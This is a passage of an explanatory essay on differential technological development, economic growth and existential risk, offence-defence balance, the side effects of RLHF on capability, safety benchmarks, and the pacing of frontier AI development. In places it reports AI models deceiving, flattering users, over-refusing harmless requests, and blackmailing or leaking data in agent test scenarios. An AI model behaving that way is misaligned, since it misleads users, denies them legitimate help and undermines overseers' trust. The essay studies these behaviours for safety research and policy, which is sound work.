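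Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same kind of result in general terms. They find that the safest growth rate can be finite when faster experimentation adds disproportionately to the hazard, but that it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all" (latest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). If there were only step risks, stopping growth for good would be safest, because nobody would take the remaining steps.

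The step risk added by going faster depends partly on the kind of protection available. Testing wastewater for new diseases can reduce the danger from any number of biological experiments at once, so running experiments at the same time may make them cheaper to protect against. Safety equipment doesn't have this advantage, because every laboratory needs its own.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. The business newsletter 2PM nonetheless treats the model as a general case against slowing down, and advises executives accordingly.

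### Poverty or rivalry?

Critics have questioned whether wealth would bring safety. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 draft made risk depend on how much people consume, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the model gives no strong reason to expect risk to fall without that link to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend directly on technology, which they believe answers him. It does answer the objection about consumption, but the hazard still falls only because they assume society can buy protection fast enough, which nobody has established for future technologies.

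Carl Shulman made a more fundamental objection in a comment reposted under Aschenbrenner's forum post. He argued that the model treats safety policy as one collective decision by all humanity, which "is assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for war. That planner would have prepared for a new coronavirus after the SARS outbreak, and no company or state would take risks with AI to get ahead of another.

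Real governments pay the full cost of a safety measure, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries. They may also fear conquest more than a global disaster. Shulman argued that this fear can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a country becomes. If he is right, economic growth doesn't reliably make governments more cautious, because poverty isn't the reason they make dangerous choices.

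Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept part of this. They write that when policy is far from the best available, acceleration may reduce risk by less, or even increase it. They also cite later work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. Rivalry weakens the argument from wealth, but it doesn't make a general slowdown safe. A slowdown would still leave rivals facing each other with existing weapons for longer and delay any technology that might protect them.

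A draft by Currie (2026), *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, adds rivalry to a growth model and reaches a conclusion between these two positions. If racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop racing, but until then they often take more risk than a single planner would. The outcome improves when they trust each other more or when the front-runner is further ahead.

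The timescale is another weakness. In the simulation, the hazard doesn't start falling for about 25 years, and the benefits of greater wealth accumulate over centuries. If the largest danger is an AI system that arrives before then, society will have to survive it without most of those benefits.

### When protection does not come with growth

Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked a narrower question, whether philanthropists should speed up academic science if doing so might also help terrorists design deadly viruses. He estimated that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He weighed this benefit against a sudden and lasting rise in yearly deaths once the viruses become possible.

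If there is no chance that the viruses end civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the extra deaths stay below about 0.15 per cent of the population a year. With eight billion people, that is about 12 million deaths a year. Clancy compared this limit with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people. Half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups' forecasts implied far fewer deaths than the limit.

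The answer is less clear once extinction is possible, because the specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely about that risk. By Clancy's calculation, the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, using the specialists' forecasts, speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but his conclusion depends on which group's forecasts he uses.

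Clancy also describes a case in which grants to academic science bring engineered viruses forward but not the protection against them, which comes from AI companies that the grants don't affect. In the worked example, moving the danger from year 10 to year 8 while leaving the protection at year 20 raises the state risk from about 18 per cent to just over 21 per cent. If science itself eventually supplies the protection, speeding up science brings both technologies forward, and Clancy agrees that this may be worthwhile because it shortens the dangerous period.

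Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked when society should stop developing AI that brings faster growth but might kill everyone. His answer depends heavily on *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and Jones found that people with such preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the growth that AI might bring. Stanford GSB's account of his work describes an AI with a 1 per cent chance of ending the world each year, which would add up to a one-in-three chance in total after about forty years. When *γ* is 2 or more, consumption can bring only a limited amount of wellbeing, and people accept far less risk. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger of early death.

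In both Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a high *γ* means that as people get richer, they care less about additional goods and more about staying alive. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, they can spend their wealth on protection, which saves the society and lets growth continue. Jones's model doesn't include that option, so the society stops growing, which is its only way to avoid further risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the speed of progress before it stops doesn't affect total risk in Jones's model, because each proportional advance in technology carries the same hazard at any speed.

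*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an EA Forum post that extends Jones's paper, also considers pauses. Its author announced in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the original results and that, with the corrected code, a pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Slowing down to learn

In the models so far, the size of the danger is known. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful. A company learns which it is by expanding the technology, and may also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear. Expansion is irreversible, so learning that way can be dangerous, but waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good.

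The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may suffer less of the harm or gain more of the benefit than the rest of society. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can expand the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself, given what it knows, and adjusts the cap as it learns more.

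They prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows. The cap stops the company from going too fast but lets it go more slowly if it has private reasons for caution. Since the company is at least as willing to take risks as society, society also benefits when the company slows down in response to its own bad news. Under an added technical condition, they also prove that this is the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

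They then assume that a harmful technology becomes safe over time, as researchers develop safeguards and governments write laws. They also assume that this happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when the technology is more widely used, because large-scale harms are harder to fix. This second assumption is nearly the reverse of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, that protection becomes more affordable as technology advances. Under these assumptions, waiting brings protection as well as knowledge, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

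Neither result shows that slower is always safer. If the evidence is good enough, the best cap may allow very rapid expansion. The cap also applies to one technology while work on its safeguards continues, so it changes the order of development and gives little support to slowing everything. The model has only one company, under a regulator who can enforce the cap, so the proofs don't cover Shulman's case, in which a government ignores the danger because it fears falling behind another.

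## Can anyone tell in advance which technologies reduce risk?

A regulator who wants to hold back a dangerous technology until its safeguards are ready has to know which technologies are dangerous and which are safeguards. This is often easy for products already in use. Nielsen gives flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as clear examples of technologies that reduce risk. But funders who want to change the order of invention have to judge technologies that nobody has built yet, and Nielsen's doubts about what counts as defensive are mostly about these judgements.

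People can misjudge a technology's risks even after it is in use. Builders used asbestos widely as a flame-retardant material before its danger to the lungs was common knowledge. CFCs, the gases that replaced ammonia in refrigerators, were safer for refrigerator owners but damaged the ozone layer. A careful reviewer at the time would probably have called CFCs a substitute technology. Nielsen observes that markets correct dangers quickly when the harm to customers is immediate and obvious, as aircraft makers did after three Comet jets crashed in the model's first year. Harm that is slow or affects everybody is much easier to miss.

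### Five disputed cases

Nielsen describes five technologies that people classify in opposite ways. One is a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons a country could still fire after being attacked. It looks dangerous because it lets one country devastate another, and protective because it is meant to deter others from using nuclear weapons. Nielsen thinks which description fits may depend on the country's institutions and military doctrine, and on how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first.

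Many analysts thought that a missile shield, such as the "Star Wars" system that Ronald Reagan proposed, would be dangerous, even though it looks protective because it stops incoming missiles. The United States would have less to fear from retaliation and so be more able to attack first, and the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. The two nuclear cases are connected, since anyone who believes that the threat of retaliation keeps the peace has reason to fear a shield that removes that threat.

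Brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine, might strengthen human thinking enough for people to keep up with superintelligent AI. They might also let companies, governments or hackers influence or even control users. Whether they reduce risk depends largely on choices that designers have yet to make, including who owns the devices and how secure they are.

Vaccines seem the safest of the five, and Nielsen thinks that on balance they reduce risk. But a government can use a vaccine as a weapon by denying it to some group, or can develop one to protect its own side in a biological war. Historical accounts, some of them disputed, describe invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native peoples while relying on their own immunity.

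The last case is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which some people see as a way to limit global warming. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large population. Nielsen presents Bostrom as an opponent too, but Bostrom's 2019 warning concerned only forms of geoengineering that would let individuals change the climate on their own. Some of this dispute would disappear if people classified particular methods instead of the whole field.

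Better engineering knowledge would not settle most of these cases, because a technology's effect on risk depends on who controls it and how rivals respond. Nielsen concludes that people need to re-evaluate their classifications regularly, using independent assessments from a variety of sources. He also suggests historical surveys of technologies that had surprising consequences, and perhaps prediction markets. Bostrom's change of mind about how soon superintelligence should arrive shows why one assessment isn't enough. However, repeated review has a limit, because a funder who reclassifies a technology can stop paying for the research but cannot withdraw results that are already public.

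### What does it mean for protection to get ahead?

Part of the confusion arises because people have used the strategy's name for several different aims. Some want protective work to advance faster than dangerous work. Others compare how much work remains on each. A stricter version requires the protection to be in use before anyone develops the dangerous technology. A fourth aim is to reduce the overlap between people who can cause harm and people who want to, which can be done without changing the technology itself, for example through background checks on buyers of explosives.

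These aims can conflict. Suppose a protection needs another 100 researcher-years of work and researchers complete 10 each year, while a danger needs 30 and they complete 5 each year. Protective work is advancing twice as fast, which is good by the first measure, but the danger will arrive in 6 years and the protection in 10.

Now suppose a discovery saves 10 researcher-years on both projects. The danger will arrive in 4 years and the protection in 9, so the gap grows from 4 years to 5. A development that Bostrom would call neutral can therefore make matters worse when the dangerous project is the slower-moving one, because it saves that project more time.

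Another precise version of the idea is to introduce a capability only when something exists to control its harmful effects. For example, physicists learned how to control a nuclear chain reaction before anyone used one to generate power. This rule requires each new capability to be an immediate improvement, so people don't have to plan the whole sequence. But it excludes anything that does some harm at first and much more good later. A safeguard can also stop working when another technology changes.

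### How growing investment can reverse the answer

In each of these versions, a technology is either protective or dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the same technology can change from one to the other as people invest more in it.

The offence-defence balance compares how much an attacker and a defender gain from a given investment. Earlier writers often expressed it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1, which implies that $6 million would overcome a $2 million defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that the ratio can change with the amount spent. A wall along half a border is of little use because an invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful.

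They applied this idea to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender misses a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, and therefore on average the same share of those the attacker finds:

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

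If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10 independently, the attacker will on average have 9 zero-days, or flaws the defender hasn't found. If a better tool lets each side find 50, that number rises to 25. It falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Anyone classifying the tool as reducing or increasing risk would therefore have to know how good it will eventually become.

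They would also have to know whether defenders will use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the good outcome assumes companies invest in defence. If the defender always finds half as many flaws as the attacker, the number of zero-days peaks at 50 instead of 25. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add. But if both sides use similar tools and so find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* forecasts roughly this pattern for AI tools, with defence eventually winning after a difficult 2026 and 2027.

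Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four conditions that together produce the pattern: a defender can hold any point it fully covers, enough investment lets it cover every point, the attacker can find gaps until then, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point. Their model of a ground invasion also meets these conditions, but missile defence probably doesn't. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, or 25 out of 100 and 250 out of 1,000, so the attacker keeps gaining if both sides expand in proportion. The ship can't solve this by filling the air with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

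All these reversals happen when both sides invest more. If only the defender finds more flaws, the number of zero-days always falls. A funder may therefore learn more by asking who will get a tool than by asking what it does. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that offensive and defensive skills in computer security overlap heavily.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance between offence and defence can be defined for computer security. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and not affect the rest. The balance could refer to money, damage, political influence or inconvenience. Even money is hard to measure, because estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn thinks it is more useful to ask whether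 a particular change would help defence than which side is ahead.

The balance between offence and defence may be more stable than this suggests. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) doubts predictions that new technologies will upset it, partly because death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* finds that stability interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The objection seems right, since a weapon that makes attack easy may cause few deaths if everyone is too frightened to use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question as unsettled and warns that AI built for defence may also speed up attacks.

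### Safety research that makes AI more capable

In AI, the same research can make a system both safer and more powerful. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an AI safety textbook, gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they improve but may also get better at deceiving people.

The most important case so far is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of a model's answers they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers worked on the method as a way to make AI systems do what people want.

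Training with human feedback also made language models more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It was slightly less toxic, though no less biased. It could also follow instructions that GPT-3 managed only with careful prompting, which mattered a lot to customers.

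Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that small models performed worse on many tests after this training. Larger models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), performed better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. The training also improved the programming ability of models that had already learned from code.

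It is easy to persuade companies to adopt a safety method that costs nothing, but such a method may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner by making AI more profitable. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends RLHF research, which its author worked on from 2017 to 2020. The author thought RLHF was not very important to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, but warned against treating all progress on RLHF as progress on safety.

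A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the claim about revenue baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Any such effect counts against safety researchers only if companies would not soon have developed RLHF themselves. If they would have, the researchers deserve less blame for the race and less credit for the models' better behaviour.

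Researchers in this position tend to argue that their work advances safety more than it advances capability. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* explains that this is hard to check because most of the ways the work might help with safety haven't happened yet. A researcher can therefore reach almost any conclusion, and will be tempted to choose one that favors their own work.

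### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurement. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

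They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, 0 means there is no relationship, and −1 means the order is reversed. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.7 on average. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

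| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
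| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on some of the other benchmarks, flattering users more and knowing more about dangerous biology. Developers therefore can't rely on greater capability to make AI safer overall.

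The correlations are less informative about individual research projects. InstructGPT started from GPT-3, so larger models' good results on TruthfulQA don't show that InstructGPT's improvement on that test was merely a gain in capability. Ren and colleagues give a similar example, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are. It combines accuracy with calibration (how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right). It can be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, but across different models its correlation with accuracy was about 0.96, so there it mostly reflects which model is more accurate.

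A property with a high correlation can still be important, but the correlation suggests that ordinary progress will probably improve it anyway, so money for safety may do more good elsewhere.

Later studies complicate the picture. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed Ren and colleagues' data and found that, apart from three jailbreak tests, many of the benchmarks that didn't track capability also had little correlation with one another.

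*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale, across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Tests that claimed to measure the same aspect of safety, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because safety has many parts and depends on the situation.

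They also found a test that seems to measure the wrong thing. One question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, is which of Maria and John is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already warned about companies using part of BBQ as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

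*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 among 21 models). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the group to 40 models.

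Correlations across a small group of models can be very misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety benchmarks, which looked like a strong trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues' highest correlations are too large to dismiss as chance, but one of around 0.3 among 26 models could easily be chance.

### A test for funders

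Ren and colleagues' work suggests funding research that improves safety more than capability. The fairest way to test whether a new method does this is to measure the same model's safety and capability before and after applying it. Using the same model prevents the effects of a larger training budget from being mistaken for a safety improvement.

The capability half of this comparison can be measured fairly well, since one score captures most of the differences between models. Safety has no equivalent score, so a funder has to name the particular danger a method is supposed to reduce, test for it in several formats, and check for side effects. On R-Judge, one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, a program that labelled every case "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 models on the main measure. Desai and colleagues found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to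 refuse too many harmless ones.

A method that makes a model safer without changing its capability is easy to judge. RLHF is harder to judge because it improved both, and there is no common scale for comparing more truthful answers with better programming. A funder who rejected everything that adds capability would avoid this problem but would also rule out much work on reliability, which makes systems both safer and easier to sell.

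The measurements may miss the largest effects. If the commenter's guess about ChatGPT is roughly right, the race that ChatGPT set off changed the order of development more than anything a before-and-after test of RLHF could have detected. To predict that in 2017, a funder would have had to forecast how Google and Microsoft would behave.

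## How much time does AI safety research need, and can it be had?

A funder who picks the right safety research still needs its results to arrive before the dangerous systems do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to adopt pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

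Whether a year or two would be enough depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) calculated how much danger a month of research would have to remove for a slowdown to succeed.

### Two promises

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, started from proposals that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published in August 2026. The group listed four ways for a government to slow a leading AI company:

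- Stop it from improving its best models for a while, and have it use all its computing power to serve customers.
- Set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 per cent.
- Make it do its AI research with older models, for example ones nine months behind its best.
- Cap the existential risk it may create, for example at 1 per cent a month, with outside assessors as judges.

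A government can promise the public a cap on the hazard, but it also has to limit the delay, because a rival country might otherwise overtake the company. The AI Futures Project estimated that the closest rival country is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore asked when a government can promise both to keep the hazard under a cap and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months.

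The model begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and each stronger AI speeds up the research that produces the next one.

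The hazard at any moment is:

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state risk, the danger of operating the current model for a month. The step risk, *k*, is the danger of each unit of progress, and *v* is the number of units the laboratory completes in a month. *S* is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves whenever *S* grows by about 0.69. As in the earlier calculation for technology as a whole, going slower adds months of state risk without reducing the step risk, so a slowdown is useful mainly for the knowledge researchers gain from it.

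That knowledge grows at a limited rate:

growth of *S* per month = *a* × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05))

Safety research uses a share *s* of computing power, normally 5 per cent. The unknown is *a*, the productivity of safety research, which Gan sets at 1 in the central case. At that value, a month of research at the normal share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff also learn by studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power. A laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the normal share, therefore learns only 2.74 times as fast.

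### Seventeen months of work

If researchers had no safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would cause a catastrophe after about eleven days on average. Gan's cap is 0.0492 a month for an industry of three companies, or about 1.6 per cent each. The final model is at about 57 times that cap, so researchers have to halve its hazard about 5.8 times.

With all computing power in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months (before rounding), and the schedule allows 30, which is the 18 months at full speed plus 12 months of delay. In general:

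least time in months = ln(final hazard ÷ cap) ÷ (*a* × 0.236)

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum time it needs doubles from 17.2 to about 34 months, which is longer than the 30-month schedule. The schedule is long enough only if productivity is at least 57% of what Gan assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). Below that, the government cannot keep both promises under any combination of pauses and minimum shares.

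The true requirement is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that all computing power goes to safety for the full 30 months, leaving none to build the final model. Gan therefore devised learn-then-replay, a policy meant to be workable. For the first 12 months, the laboratory does only safety research. It then follows its original development path one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the capability research that would have taken half of the total takes only an eighth, and the rest stays in safety research.

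This policy keeps both promises if research productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At that level, it leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe over the whole period, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The 75 per cent figure assumes more productive research, so the comparison slightly understates the benefit. At the assumed productivity, the policy leaves a 2 per cent risk.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to Gan's assumption | Least time needed to meet the cap | What a government can promise |
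|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34 months | No rule keeps both promises |
| 0.57 | 30 months | The break-even point; from here to 0.69 the answer is unknown |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Learn-then-replay works, with 8 per cent risk |
| 1.00 | 17 months | Learn-then-replay works, with 2 per cent risk, or 8 per cent in a cheaper version |

Under the full version, customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years and 13 per cent of the value of the first five. Gan measures only what customers lose, but a company without customers for that long would also need somebody else to pay for its computers. Under the version that lasts 7.5 months before development resumes, customers lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value, but a government can rely on this version only if it is sure that productivity is no lower than Gan assumes.

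Keeping the promises wouldn't by itself make anyone very safe. A hazard that stayed at the cap for 30 months would add up to a 77 per cent risk, slightly worse than developing at full speed. Learn-then-replay is much less risky because the hazard stays far below the cap until near the end. Gan points out that a government could limit total hazard directly by giving companies a hazard budget for the whole period.

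A cap also leaves the date of development uncertain. In Gan's simulation of a company that slows down just enough to stay under the cap, the delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Fixed shares of computing power make the date known but leave the level of risk unknown. A government may prefer fixed shares if it fears a rival, or a cap if it fears the technology.

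### Where the numbers come from

Almost all the important inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the year of delay. The group also judged that a system of outside assessors and risk caps would lower the risk to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The central value for productivity is therefore derived from the group's guess rather than from observations of what research has achieved.

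Other forecasters are much less pessimistic. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stayed the same.

That result is less reassuring for Gan's thresholds than it seems, because the rerun tightens the cap in proportion to the risk. If the cap instead stays at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the final model is about 12 times too hazardous, the minimum time falls to 10.5 months, and the break-even productivity falls to 0.35. With a full-speed risk of 10 per cent, the minimum time is about six months and the break-even productivity is 0.21. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about whether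 enough time is available, even if they agree about how productive safety research is.

The break-even productivity also depends on how long the government can delay. Amodei has written that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the government can delay for only six months, the break-even productivity rises to 0.72. If it can delay for two years, the most Amodei hopes for, the figure falls to 0.41.

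The riskiest assumption is that knowledge gained from early models protects later ones equally well. If half of that knowledge loses its value by the end of the period, learn-then-replay works only when research is more productive than Gan assumes in the central case.

### When to take the time

Extra time is worth more at some points than at others. For a short pause, Gan gives a simple rule:

hazard saved per month of pause = *m* × *A* − *w*

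Here *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of staying at the present level for that month. At the beginning, with safety research at its normal share, the value *mA* − *w* is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, roughly 8 per cent of the total hazard. The value falls steadily and becomes negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

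Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive, cheat or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little relevant behavior to study. Today's models provide far more.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause still works best at the beginning even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half the early knowledge also loses its value, the best starting date moves to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent. Waiting can also break the other promise, because the hazard at full speed passes the cap in month 13 and a later pause cannot undo that.

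In *AI Safety Tax Dynamics* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt approached the timing question through the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance required to make a system safe. He treated this tax as changing with capability. Weak systems need little protection because they can do little harm. The tax rises as systems approach and pass human ability, because they can then cause a catastrophe while safety methods are still immature. It may fall again for much stronger systems, because AI could have done much of the safety research by then. He expected the tax to peak with mildly or moderately superhuman systems.

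If he is right, developers could easily do enough safety work for years and still fall short at the peak. Anything that reduces the resources that safety research needs before then is especially valuable, including AI that can do the research itself. Gan's scenario also concentrates the danger in a short period, and three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months of the 18. The scenario also assumes that the danger ends when the final model is complete, for example because an AI that people still control can help make its successors safe. Cotton-Barratt's reasoning partly supports that assumption, but only for developers who get past the peak.

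In the worst case, researchers learn nothing from a slowdown. In Gan's scenario, fixed shares of computing power then raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at each dangerous level. Making the laboratory use older models for research raises the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes near the end. A 12-month pause at the beginning still lowers the risk by almost five points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later moves through the dangerous levels more quickly. Gan accepts that this result could reverse if, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn, rushing makes each step riskier.

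### How productive is safety research?

No published study measures how much catastrophic hazard safety research removes, but several from 2026 offer relevant evidence. The most encouraging is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. AI agents at Anthropic did alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

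If agents can do this on large models too, a laboratory could do much more safety research by buying more computing power, and productivity might rise well above Gan's assumption. But these agents worked on known failures that could be scored, so they could try a method, see the result and try again. A catastrophe is more likely to come from a failure that nobody has yet described, for which researchers have no score.

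Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals and compared the answers with experts' choices. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and about 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, the 60 per cent may have been partly luck, but the rerun gives no sign that models' judgement is improving along with their general ability.

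Research requires both choosing ideas well and executing them. Agents that execute ideas quickly but choose them badly will produce a lot of work that has less effect on the hazard. People can choose the ideas for a while, but they then become the bottleneck, so Gan's growing supply of computing power would help less than the model assumes.

AI may be speeding up capability research more than safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* mentions a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Nobody has a comparable figure for safety research.

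METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, suggests that we can't judge past safety research by how safe models are now. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. In Gan's equation, the hazard was low because *h* was small, so we can infer little about *S* from it.

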